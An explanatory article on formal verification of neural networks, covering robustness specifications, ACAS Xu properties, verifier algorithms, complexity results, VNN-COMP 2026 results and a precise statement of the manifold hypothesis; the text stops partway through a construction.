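# Formal verification of machine-learning systems and the assumption that data lie on low-dimensional manifolds

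## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit meets an exact, written requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The tool reports whether the property holds, and if it doesn't, the tool normally provides a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails.

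Over the past decade, researchers have applied this procedure to neural networks, the trained programs that recognise images, produce text and steer machines. The system is easy to write down, but the environment and the property are much harder, largely because nobody can state exactly which inputs a network will receive.

### A trained network is a function

Training a network means adjusting its weights, which may number in the thousands or billions, until its outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is an ordinary function f that takes a list of numbers (a vector) and returns another. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel brightnesses and the outputs are scores, one per class. The network's answer is the class with the best score.

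*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a neural network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple "activation function" to the result. ReLU, a very common one, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Bollig gives two toy networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The weights of the first are all 1, 0 or −1, and it computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it is hard to tell from them what it computes. It returns 107.9 for the input (100, 0), so it does not always closely approximate the first network, although three other tests suggest that it does. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all within a quarter of the larger input.

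A proof about a neural network has to cover all of the infinitely many inputs in some range, while a test covers only one. For a network this small, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 100, and x₂ is at least as large as x₁. Then two of the ReLUs always pass their value through, the third always gives zero, and the network reduces to 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂. The right answer is x₂, so the error is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂, which always lies between −0.69 and 0.07. This proves the bound for every pair in the region without running the network on any of them. No such bound exists where x₁ is larger, as (100, 0) shows.

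### Specifications and the programs that check them

The statement just proved has the shape that most of the field uses:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P specifies which inputs the statement covers, and the postcondition Q specifies what the output must satisfy. Q may also mention the input x if the two must be compared, as in the toy example. A statement of this kind is called a specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) defines the neural network verification problem as deciding whether such a statement is true of a given network.

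A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether such a property holds. It usually searches for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. Verifiers compete every year on shared problems. In the 2026 round, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, got nothing for giving up, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

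The lopsided scoring makes sense, because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false things is worse than none. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. For ReLU networks and conditions built from linear inequalities, Bollig shows that an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that its method was sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the method still ran out of time on 5 of the 171 questions in the main experiment.

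In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, a person or another program writes the proof, and a small trusted core checks every step. These tools can express almost any mathematical claim, including claims about the software around a network. A verifier finds the proof itself, but it accepts only a narrow kind of question, and users must trust a large piece of code written for speed. Cordeiro and colleagues list several projects that have formalised networks inside proof assistants, and note that this work has so far developed separately from the mainstream verifiers.

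### Local robustness

Research on the most studied property, robustness, grew out of a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and co-authors that tiny changes to an image could make an accurate classifier give a different answer. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, shows this effect on handwritten digits. A network recognises a 0 with high confidence, but when someone adds a faint pattern, it reports a 5, although a person still sees a 0. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

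Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near one chosen input x₀:

for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class of f(x) = class of f(x₀)

The double bars stand for distance, commonly measured as the largest change to any single coordinate. With that measure, ε = 0.005 means that no pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.005. Cordeiro and colleagues use a variant in which Q limits how much the output scores may change.

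Katz and colleagues checked five arbitrary inputs to a small aircraft-control network. For one, they found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025. For three others, they proved that there was none within 0.1. Robustness therefore varies from point to point, and proving it at one point does not establish it at another.

The formula also doesn't require the network's answer to be right. If the network mislabels x₀, local robustness guarantees that it will mislabel the neighbours too. Many specifications therefore put the true label of x₀ into Q. That label can't be derived mathematically and generally comes from a person who looked at the picture.

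### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people try to verify by where the inputs in P come from.

**Geometric properties** concern how a network behaves near the data points. Examples include local robustness and local equivalence, which requires two networks, such as a large one and its compressed replacement, to agree near those points. Stating such a property requires knowing where the data points lie, but not what the numbers mean.

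In one usage, a **hyper-property** must hold for every input. The standard case is global robustness, which requires that if any two inputs x and x′ are close, f(x) and f(x′) are close too. Elsewhere, as in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), the word means a property that relates several runs of the network. Global robustness fits both meanings. Fairness and monotonicity can take a similar form. A fairness property might require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, also uses a loan example for monotonicity, in which a higher income, all else equal, should never turn an approval into a refusal.

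These properties are hard to prove. To check global robustness, Katz and colleagues had to encode two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only with small networks. If "close" outputs means "the same class", no useful classifier of continuous inputs can be globally robust, because wherever two classes meet, there are inputs arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the border. Cordeiro and colleagues mention versions of the property that avoid this problem by allowing the class to change near the border. Until recently, the standard specification format could not describe two networks at once, but Ladner and colleagues report that its 2026 version can.

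**Domain-specific properties** depend on what the inputs represent and are usually stated as ranges for the inputs and outputs. The best-known example comes from aviation.

### ACAS Xu and its Property 3

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, to reproduce the table. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five output scores, one per advisory, and the system issues the advisory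 with the *lowest* score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition is a box in five dimensions:

| Input | Range in Property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of dead ahead |
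| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in about eight hours of computing. ACAS Xu is still one of the competition's benchmarks in 2026.

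The theorem applies to a real design, but it is a modest result. At those speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so the box covers only a small part of the possible encounters. A network that always advised a hard left turn would satisfy the property. The theorem also concerns a single run of the network, whereas a collision results from many runs, with an aircraft turning between them.

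Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows the advice instantly and that the intruder flies in a straight line. Their search usually took less than a minute to find near-collisions, which they then reproduced with the original networks. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

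They also randomly simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical gap was closing. These produced about seven near-collisions, none with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas they had found one at 964 feet per second through systematic search.

Specifications can also be wrong, as Property 2 was. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, and report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable.

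### Why "recognises a pedestrian" has no formula

Property 3 could be written because each input to ACAS Xu has a meaning that an engineer can name, whereas a camera supplies only pixels. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) considers the requirement that a driving system detect every pedestrian in any image that contains one, whatever the weather or camera angle. Both halves of the formula are missing. P would have to describe all images with pedestrians in them. Q would have to refer to where the pedestrians are, and anyone who could compute that from the pixels without error would already have the detector. Bollig similarly remarks that if people could write down a definition that distinguishes dogs from cats, they probably would not need the network. Part of the problem is vocabulary. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* left the question open in 2016, and *Using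 Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the problem to the pixel array, a kind of input that the symbols of a logical language do not map onto.

The remaining standard is human judgement. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, model it as a function from images to labels that the classifier ought to match. But nobody has written that function down. People know its values only on a finite set of labelled examples, which is why they train a network.

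Huang and colleagues respond by verifying a narrower property, robustness. The user picks an image and a region around it in which every picture is assumed to deserve the same label, and the verifier checks that the network's label stays constant there. The method therefore relies on a separate human judgement for each image the user picks.

In 2016, Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole car instead of the network, by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This requirement can be written as a formula, but proving it still takes some account of what the camera delivers when an object is ahead. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their later survey. The constraints they can derive for the network from such a requirement guide the search for counterexamples but are not a specification of the network.

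### Which inputs?

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and nearly all of them look like static. If the input condition P includes every one, the proof has to cover static, where it may fail for reasons that don't matter in use. If P includes only images within a small distance of a training image, the proof may succeed but not cover new images from the camera.

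Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover the inputs that a network will encounter in operation, which they call the data manifold. A manifold is a space, such as a curve or a surface, that looks like ordinary space of some fixed dimension when viewed close up. The hope is that realistic inputs lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and that a description of that manifold could serve as P.

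Cordeiro and colleagues concede that in most cases no precise definition of that set of inputs exists. An attacker can also choose inputs outside it. We therefore have to decide which inputs a proof should cover before we can ask whether a network's behaviour is provable.

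## How do verifiers find proofs, and how large a network can they handle?

Suppose the inputs a proof should cover form a box, with a lowest and highest value for each input variable, as they do in ACAS Xu's Property 3 and commonly in local robustness.

Bollig's toy network was easy to verify because none of its ReLUs changed behaviour within the chosen region. A ReLU is *unstable* if it passes its value through for some inputs in the region and gives zero for others. Unstable ReLUs are the main difficulty for verifiers, which differ mostly in how they treat them.

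A network with two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0.4 and 0.6

Suppose the specification is that y ≥ 0.75 everywhere in this box. This is true, since the smallest value of y is 0.8, but some methods cannot prove it.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method pushes the range of each quantity through the network, one operation at a time:

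1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
3. The first ReLU therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.2.
4. So y is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

This proves y ≥ 0.6, which falls short of 0.75, so a verifier that used only intervals would return "unknown". The bound is loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they depend on the same inputs. The first ReLU reaches its minimum of 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4), where the second is zero. The second reaches its maximum of 0.2 at (0.6, 0.4), where the first is 1.0. No input gives both extremes. In a deep network this slack tends to build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to be useful.

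### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of ranges. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so the first ReLU is stable and equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The second is unstable. Write b for x₁ − x₂. As b runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the graph of ReLU(b) stays at zero until b = 0 and then climbs to 0.2. The straight line that joins the two ends of this graph lies above all of it:

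ReLU(b) ≤ 0.5b + 0.1

Because the network subtracts this ReLU, an upper bound on it gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. This proves y ≥ 0.7, and no other single upper line gives a better bound. At b = 0 the line is 0.1 above the true ReLU, which equals the gap between 0.7 and the correct answer.

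*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) generalized this idea into a method called CROWN. The verifier bounds each neuron with its own pair of lines and combines them into bounds on the output. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, and returns a distance within which no adversarial example exists. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the bounds by gradient ascent.

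### Branch and bound

A single line can't follow the bend in a ReLU. If the verifier splits the problem at the bend, though, no approximation is necessary:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second ReLU is zero, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8.

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so y ≥ 0.8. The bound is exact, because (0.4, 0.4) gives 0.8.

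Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. The verifier computes a relaxation for the whole box. If the bound isn't good enough, it splits the problem and computes a new relaxation for each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and splits the others again. A network with k unstable ReLUs can have 2ᵏ cases, which for k = 50 is more than 10¹⁵. The method is practical only if the bounds are good enough to settle most parts early.

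A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the example's box into four equal squares raises the relaxation's bound from 0.7 to 0.75, which just meets the specification. Further halvings give 0.775 and 0.7875, but the bound never reaches 0.8, because the square in the corner at (0.4, 0.4) always contains inputs on both sides of the bend. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. It is infeasible for a photograph if every pixel may vary, because halving each of 3,072 ranges produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

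A bound that is too loose to prove the specification can still show that some inputs are safe. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) discard those inputs and compute a new bound for the rest. In the example, the relaxation showed that y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1. An input can violate the specification only if this lower bound is below 0.75, which requires x₁ below 0.5 and x₂ below about 0.433. A fresh relaxation on that smaller box gives y ≥ 0.775, which completes the proof without a split. The method repeats this process using zonotopes, which are shadows of higher-dimensional cubes, and combines it with splitting. This considerably reduces the number of subproblems, although the worst case remains exponential.

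### Lipschitz certification

The methods so far analyse one box at a time. Another approach bounds the network's sensitivity over all inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance ε never moves the output by more than L × ε. If the output is more than L × ε from the threshold, no input change of size ε can move it across.

The example's box consists of all points within ε = 0.1 of its centre (0.5, 0.5). At the centre, y = 1, which is 0.25 above the required 0.75. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 2, so y can drop by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 within the box, and the specification holds.

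L is hard to find. The usual shortcut multiplies the constants of the layers. In the example, changing both inputs by 0.1 can change x₁ + x₂, or x₁ − x₂, by 0.2, so the first layer has constant 2. The ReLUs have constant 1, and the final subtraction has constant 2 because its two terms might move in opposite directions. The product is 4, which guarantees only y ≥ 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, no better than the interval bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this product as typically far too pessimistic for an ordinary trained network.

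Designers can avoid the problem by building networks for which the product is tight. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the example's layers have constants √2, 1 and √2, whose product is the true value, 2. The product is exact because the first layer stretches every direction by the same factor. Many Lipschitz networks use orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so the whole network has L = 1. Certification then takes a single run of the network. For a classifier with several scores, the margin is the gap between the best score and the runner-up. In Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues require this margin to exceed √2 × L × ε, because the best score may fall while the runner-up rises.

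This approach reaches the largest networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and certified them this way. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they improved the share of images both classified correctly and certified at a Euclidean distance of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. That distance is modest, since changing each of the 150,528 numbers in an image, which lie between 0 and 1, by 1/255 moves the image by about 1.5.

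The method also depends on how engineers build and train the network. An L of 1 helps little if the margins are tiny, so training has to enlarge them. Standard attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind modern language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

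### Does NP-completeness make verification hopeless?

The exponential worst case of branch and bound reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a specification built from linear inequalities is NP-complete.

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as this evidence. Once the list is fixed, the network reduces to linear formulas, and the remaining question is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

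"Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as anything in NP. ReLU networks can imitate formulas of Boolean logic, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, and nobody has a fast general method for that. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in the original proofs and repaired them, so the theorem still holds.

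Restricting the shape of the network doesn't make verification much easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove the same for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, if the depth is unlimited. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), the problem is still NP-complete when a small error in the answer is allowed, and it appears to be even harder for quantized networks, which store their numbers in a few bits.

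Networks that act repeatedly are harder to verify. Bournez and colleagues consider a network of width four that takes its own output as its next input. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether such a network will ever enter a forbidden region. This matters for controllers, such as the ACAS Xu loop that Bak and Tran analysed. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited.

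Unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists expect, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. But a verifier may still be fast on the networks that people train, or it may sacrifice completeness for speed, as interval propagation does. NP-completeness concerns how running time grows in the worst case, and a given network may be nowhere near the worst case. It therefore doesn't by itself rule out complete verification in close to real time for networks of interesting size, although Brau and colleagues conclude that it does.

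One benchmark in the annual verification competition consists of 100 networks deliberately built to be hard to verify. They encode logical formulas, using constructions inspired by Katz and colleagues. Four tools solved all 100 in 2026. The formulas had at most 100 variables, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that worst-case hardness may not stop verifiers at moderate sizes.

### The 2026 competition

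The VNN-COMP competition is the best single source on what verifiers can do. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and a tool gains nothing by finishing before the time limit. On each benchmark the best tool receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

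Thirteen tools entered in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, up from 16 benchmarks the year before. The applications included aircraft advisories, power grids, malware detection, filters for chatbot questions and classifiers that receive their images from a generator. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the leading tools:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
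|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished far ahead of their group's older verifier, nnenum, which entered about half the benchmarks and came eleventh.

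A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives some idea of how much branching helps. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if these methods fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Finding a counterexample often takes little more than a good attack, whereas proofs tend to require branching. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the instances that CROWN could already prove.

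### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The networks in the competition ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier from 2014. If size were the main obstacle, the largest networks would be the hardest, but α,β-CROWN's results don't follow that pattern:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that may vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
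|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | from a single pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |

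The number of free inputs explains part of this. The lattice networks may have 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input box into small pieces. Some of the VGG-16 specifications also let only a few pixels change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed.

Smaller perturbations are also easier to verify, because they leave fewer ReLUs unstable. In the MetaRoom benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances on image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters. The proofs cover very small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, but a robot's camera will move much further.

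The vision transformers are the clearest case of a small network that is hard to verify. They have roughly one two-thousandth of VGG-16's parameters. Their designers had already reduced them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each specification allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, a single brightness level, yet α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of the 200 instances. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose.

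These 200 instances aren't a typical sample, because the designers removed those that were easy to prove or disprove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result deserves caution because Ladner and colleagues warn that a benchmark with hardly any false properties may fail to expose an unsound verifier, and because the organisers penalised some of ACT's answers on two other benchmarks.

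On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. Most of the robustness properties were false, so no verifier could have proved many of them.

### Training networks to be provable

Certified training is meant to make a network both robust and easy to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the error on each example. Certified training also lowers an upper bound, often computed by interval propagation, on the error anywhere in a box around the example. Interval bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but they are quick enough to compute at every training step, and training moves the weights towards values that make the bounds tighter. Adversarial training is similar but uses the worst input that an attack finds. It can make a network more robust, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger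 attack might find a worse input.

For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that mixes the two. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. In this table, standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proved local robustness.

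| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
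| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. For about two thirds of them, a verifier has proved that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel value will make the first network err. The network's certified accuracy is 17.5 points lower than its standard accuracy. Timeouts account for 6.58 of these points if they occurred only on correctly classified images, and the remaining 11 or so presumably come from images for which the verifier found a counterexample.

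Training for the larger perturbation of 8/255 lowers standard accuracy by more than 26 points but reduces timeouts to just over 1%. Verification became easier with the larger perturbation, probably because the training made the network simpler to bound.

These results don't show whether the wide or the normal network is more robust at 2/255, because the verifier ran out of time on too many properties. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If every timed-out property were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the normal network.

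## What exactly does the manifold hypothesis say?

Certified accuracy is measured on small boxes around images already collected, whereas the data manifold proposed by Cordeiro and colleagues would also include new images. Their proposal rests on the manifold hypothesis, which people usually state loosely as the claim that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold.

Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, observes that researchers have rarely stated the manifold hypothesis rigorously, and separates two versions of it. The local version is that a particular dataset has low-dimensional manifold structure, and the global version is that many real-world datasets do. A specification for one network needs only the local version, but that version must be stated exactly because a verifier can't use a tendency as its precondition P.

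### Manifolds and dimension

A circle is a manifold of dimension 1, because any short piece of it is a slightly bent line segment. The surface of a ball has dimension 2.

Freeborn's example is a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Each point on it has three coordinates, but two numbers, its distance along the roll and its distance across, are enough to locate it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 2, although the recorded dimension is 3. The hope is that images are similar. A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, but a few curves, loops and lines might describe most of what distinguishes one digit from another.

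The letter Y is not a manifold, because a manifold must look like ordinary space near every point. Near most of its points the Y looks like a line, but three arms meet at the junction, and no piece around the junction looks like a piece of a line, however small. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, use this example to argue that the manifold hypothesis has the wrong name. The Y is one-dimensional but not a manifold, while a sphere of dimension 999,999 in a space of a million dimensions is a high-dimensional manifold. In their view, data scientists have good reason to believe that data are low-dimensional but much less reason to believe that the data form a manifold, since most real data branch or change dimension from place to place.

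For some purposes the distinction hardly matters. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*, a 2024 paper on estimating curvature and dimension, remarks that the hypothesis "need only be a metaphor" for methods that use small neighbourhoods, since these work wherever the data resemble a manifold. A proof about every input in a set must also cover the junction, because a counterexample may lie there.

### Volume and reach

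Dimension alone is a weak description of a shape. Two further quantities measure how complicated a manifold is.

A manifold's *volume* is its size in its own dimension, which is length for a curve and area for a surface. Its *reach* is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle, while any point less than 1 away from the circle has only one nearest point on it.

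Reach can be small because a shape bends sharply or because it nearly touches itself. A circle of radius 0.01 has reach 0.01, and the letter V has reach zero because points just inside the corner, midway between the arms, are equally close to both. If two parallel strands of a curve run 0.01 apart, the reach is at most 0.005, even if both strands are straight.

A tightly wound spiral shows why these quantities are needed. Suppose it fills a disc of radius 1, with successive turns 0.01 apart. The spiral is a one-dimensional curve, yet every point of the disc is within 0.01 of it. If dimension and closeness were the only criteria, any data in the disc would count as nearly one-dimensional. The spiral's length, about 314, and its reach, at most 0.005, show how tightly it is wound.

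### The hypothesis as a formula

With these quantities the slogan becomes a statement that is either true or false. Fix five numbers d, V, τ, r and δ, and let x be a random input from the distribution the network will face. The hypothesis is then:

there is a manifold M of dimension at most d, volume at most V and reach at least τ, such that Pr[distance from x to M ≤ r] ≥ 1 − δ

Each number excludes something, as becomes clear when its limit is dropped:

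| Parameter | What qualifies if the limit is dropped |
|---|---|
| d, the dimension | the whole space of possible images, which is itself a manifold |
| V, the volume | a manifold long enough to pass near everything |
| τ, the reach | a manifold that bends sharply, folds back on itself or breaks into tiny loops |
| r, the distance | a manifold far away from the data |
| δ, the share left out | a manifold that misses most of the inputs |

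The reach τ has to be well above r. A smooth closed curve drawn around the letter Y, about r from its strokes, is a one-dimensional manifold, and the whole Y lies within about r of it. Without a condition on τ, the Y would therefore fit the hypothesis despite its junction. But the points of the Y lie midway between the two sides of the curve, so the curve's reach is only about r, and requiring τ to be well above r rules it out. This requirement also gives every input within r of M a single nearest point on M, which one can think of as the input with its noise removed.

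Even a small share δ can matter in safety work. If δ is 0.001, one input in a thousand may lie anywhere, and these inputs may well come from the rare situations in which a failure does the most harm.

Mathematicians usually replace the last two numbers with an average. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, require the mean squared distance from the data to M to be at most ε. This also limits the share of inputs farther than r from M to at most ε/r². With ε = 0.0001 and r = 0.1, that share is at most 1%.

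### Without the bounds, every finite dataset qualifies

If nothing limits volume and reach, a smooth curve passes exactly through any finite set of points. Freeborn mentions such a curve as the extreme case of overfitting, and it is easy to construct:

1. Choose a direction in which no two data points are level with each other. One always exists, because a finite set of points rules out only a few directions. Let t be the position along it.
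2. For each of the other coordinates, find a polynomial in t that takes the right value at every data point.
3. Together the polynomials trace a curve. It is smooth, and it never crosses itself because t always increases.

The 60,000 MNIST training images lie on a curve of this kind. So do the same images mixed with 60,000 pictures of static.

Two nearly identical images may be far apart along the curve. A stricter hypothesis would require distances in the data to match distances on the manifold, measured along shortest paths within it. In *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, Liu, Li and Li (2026) studied which finite sets of distances could meet this requirement.

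Sometimes no smooth manifold matches a set of distances exactly. One example is a star with a centre and three tips, A, B and C, where each tip is at distance 1 from the centre and 2 from the other tips. If these four points lay on a smooth manifold with exactly these distances, the route from A through the centre to B would have length 2, so it would be a shortest path. Shortest paths on a smooth manifold have no corners, so the directions from the centre to A and to B would have to be opposite. The same argument applies to A and C, and to B and C. But if B and C are both opposite to A, they lie in the same direction from the centre, so they can't be opposite to each other.

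An almost exact match is always possible. For any finite set of points with distances d(x, y) between them, and any ε > 0, Liu and colleagues construct a smooth closed surface on which the corresponding distances lie between d(x, y) and (1 + ε) × d(x, y). They build it from tubes:

1. Place the points in three-dimensional space so that no four lie in one plane, and join every pair with a straight line. No two of these lines cross.
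2. Shrink the drawing until every line is shorter than the distance it represents. Then add wiggles to each line until it is slightly longer than that distance.
3. Thicken the lines into thin tubes that merge smoothly at the points, and keep the outer surface.

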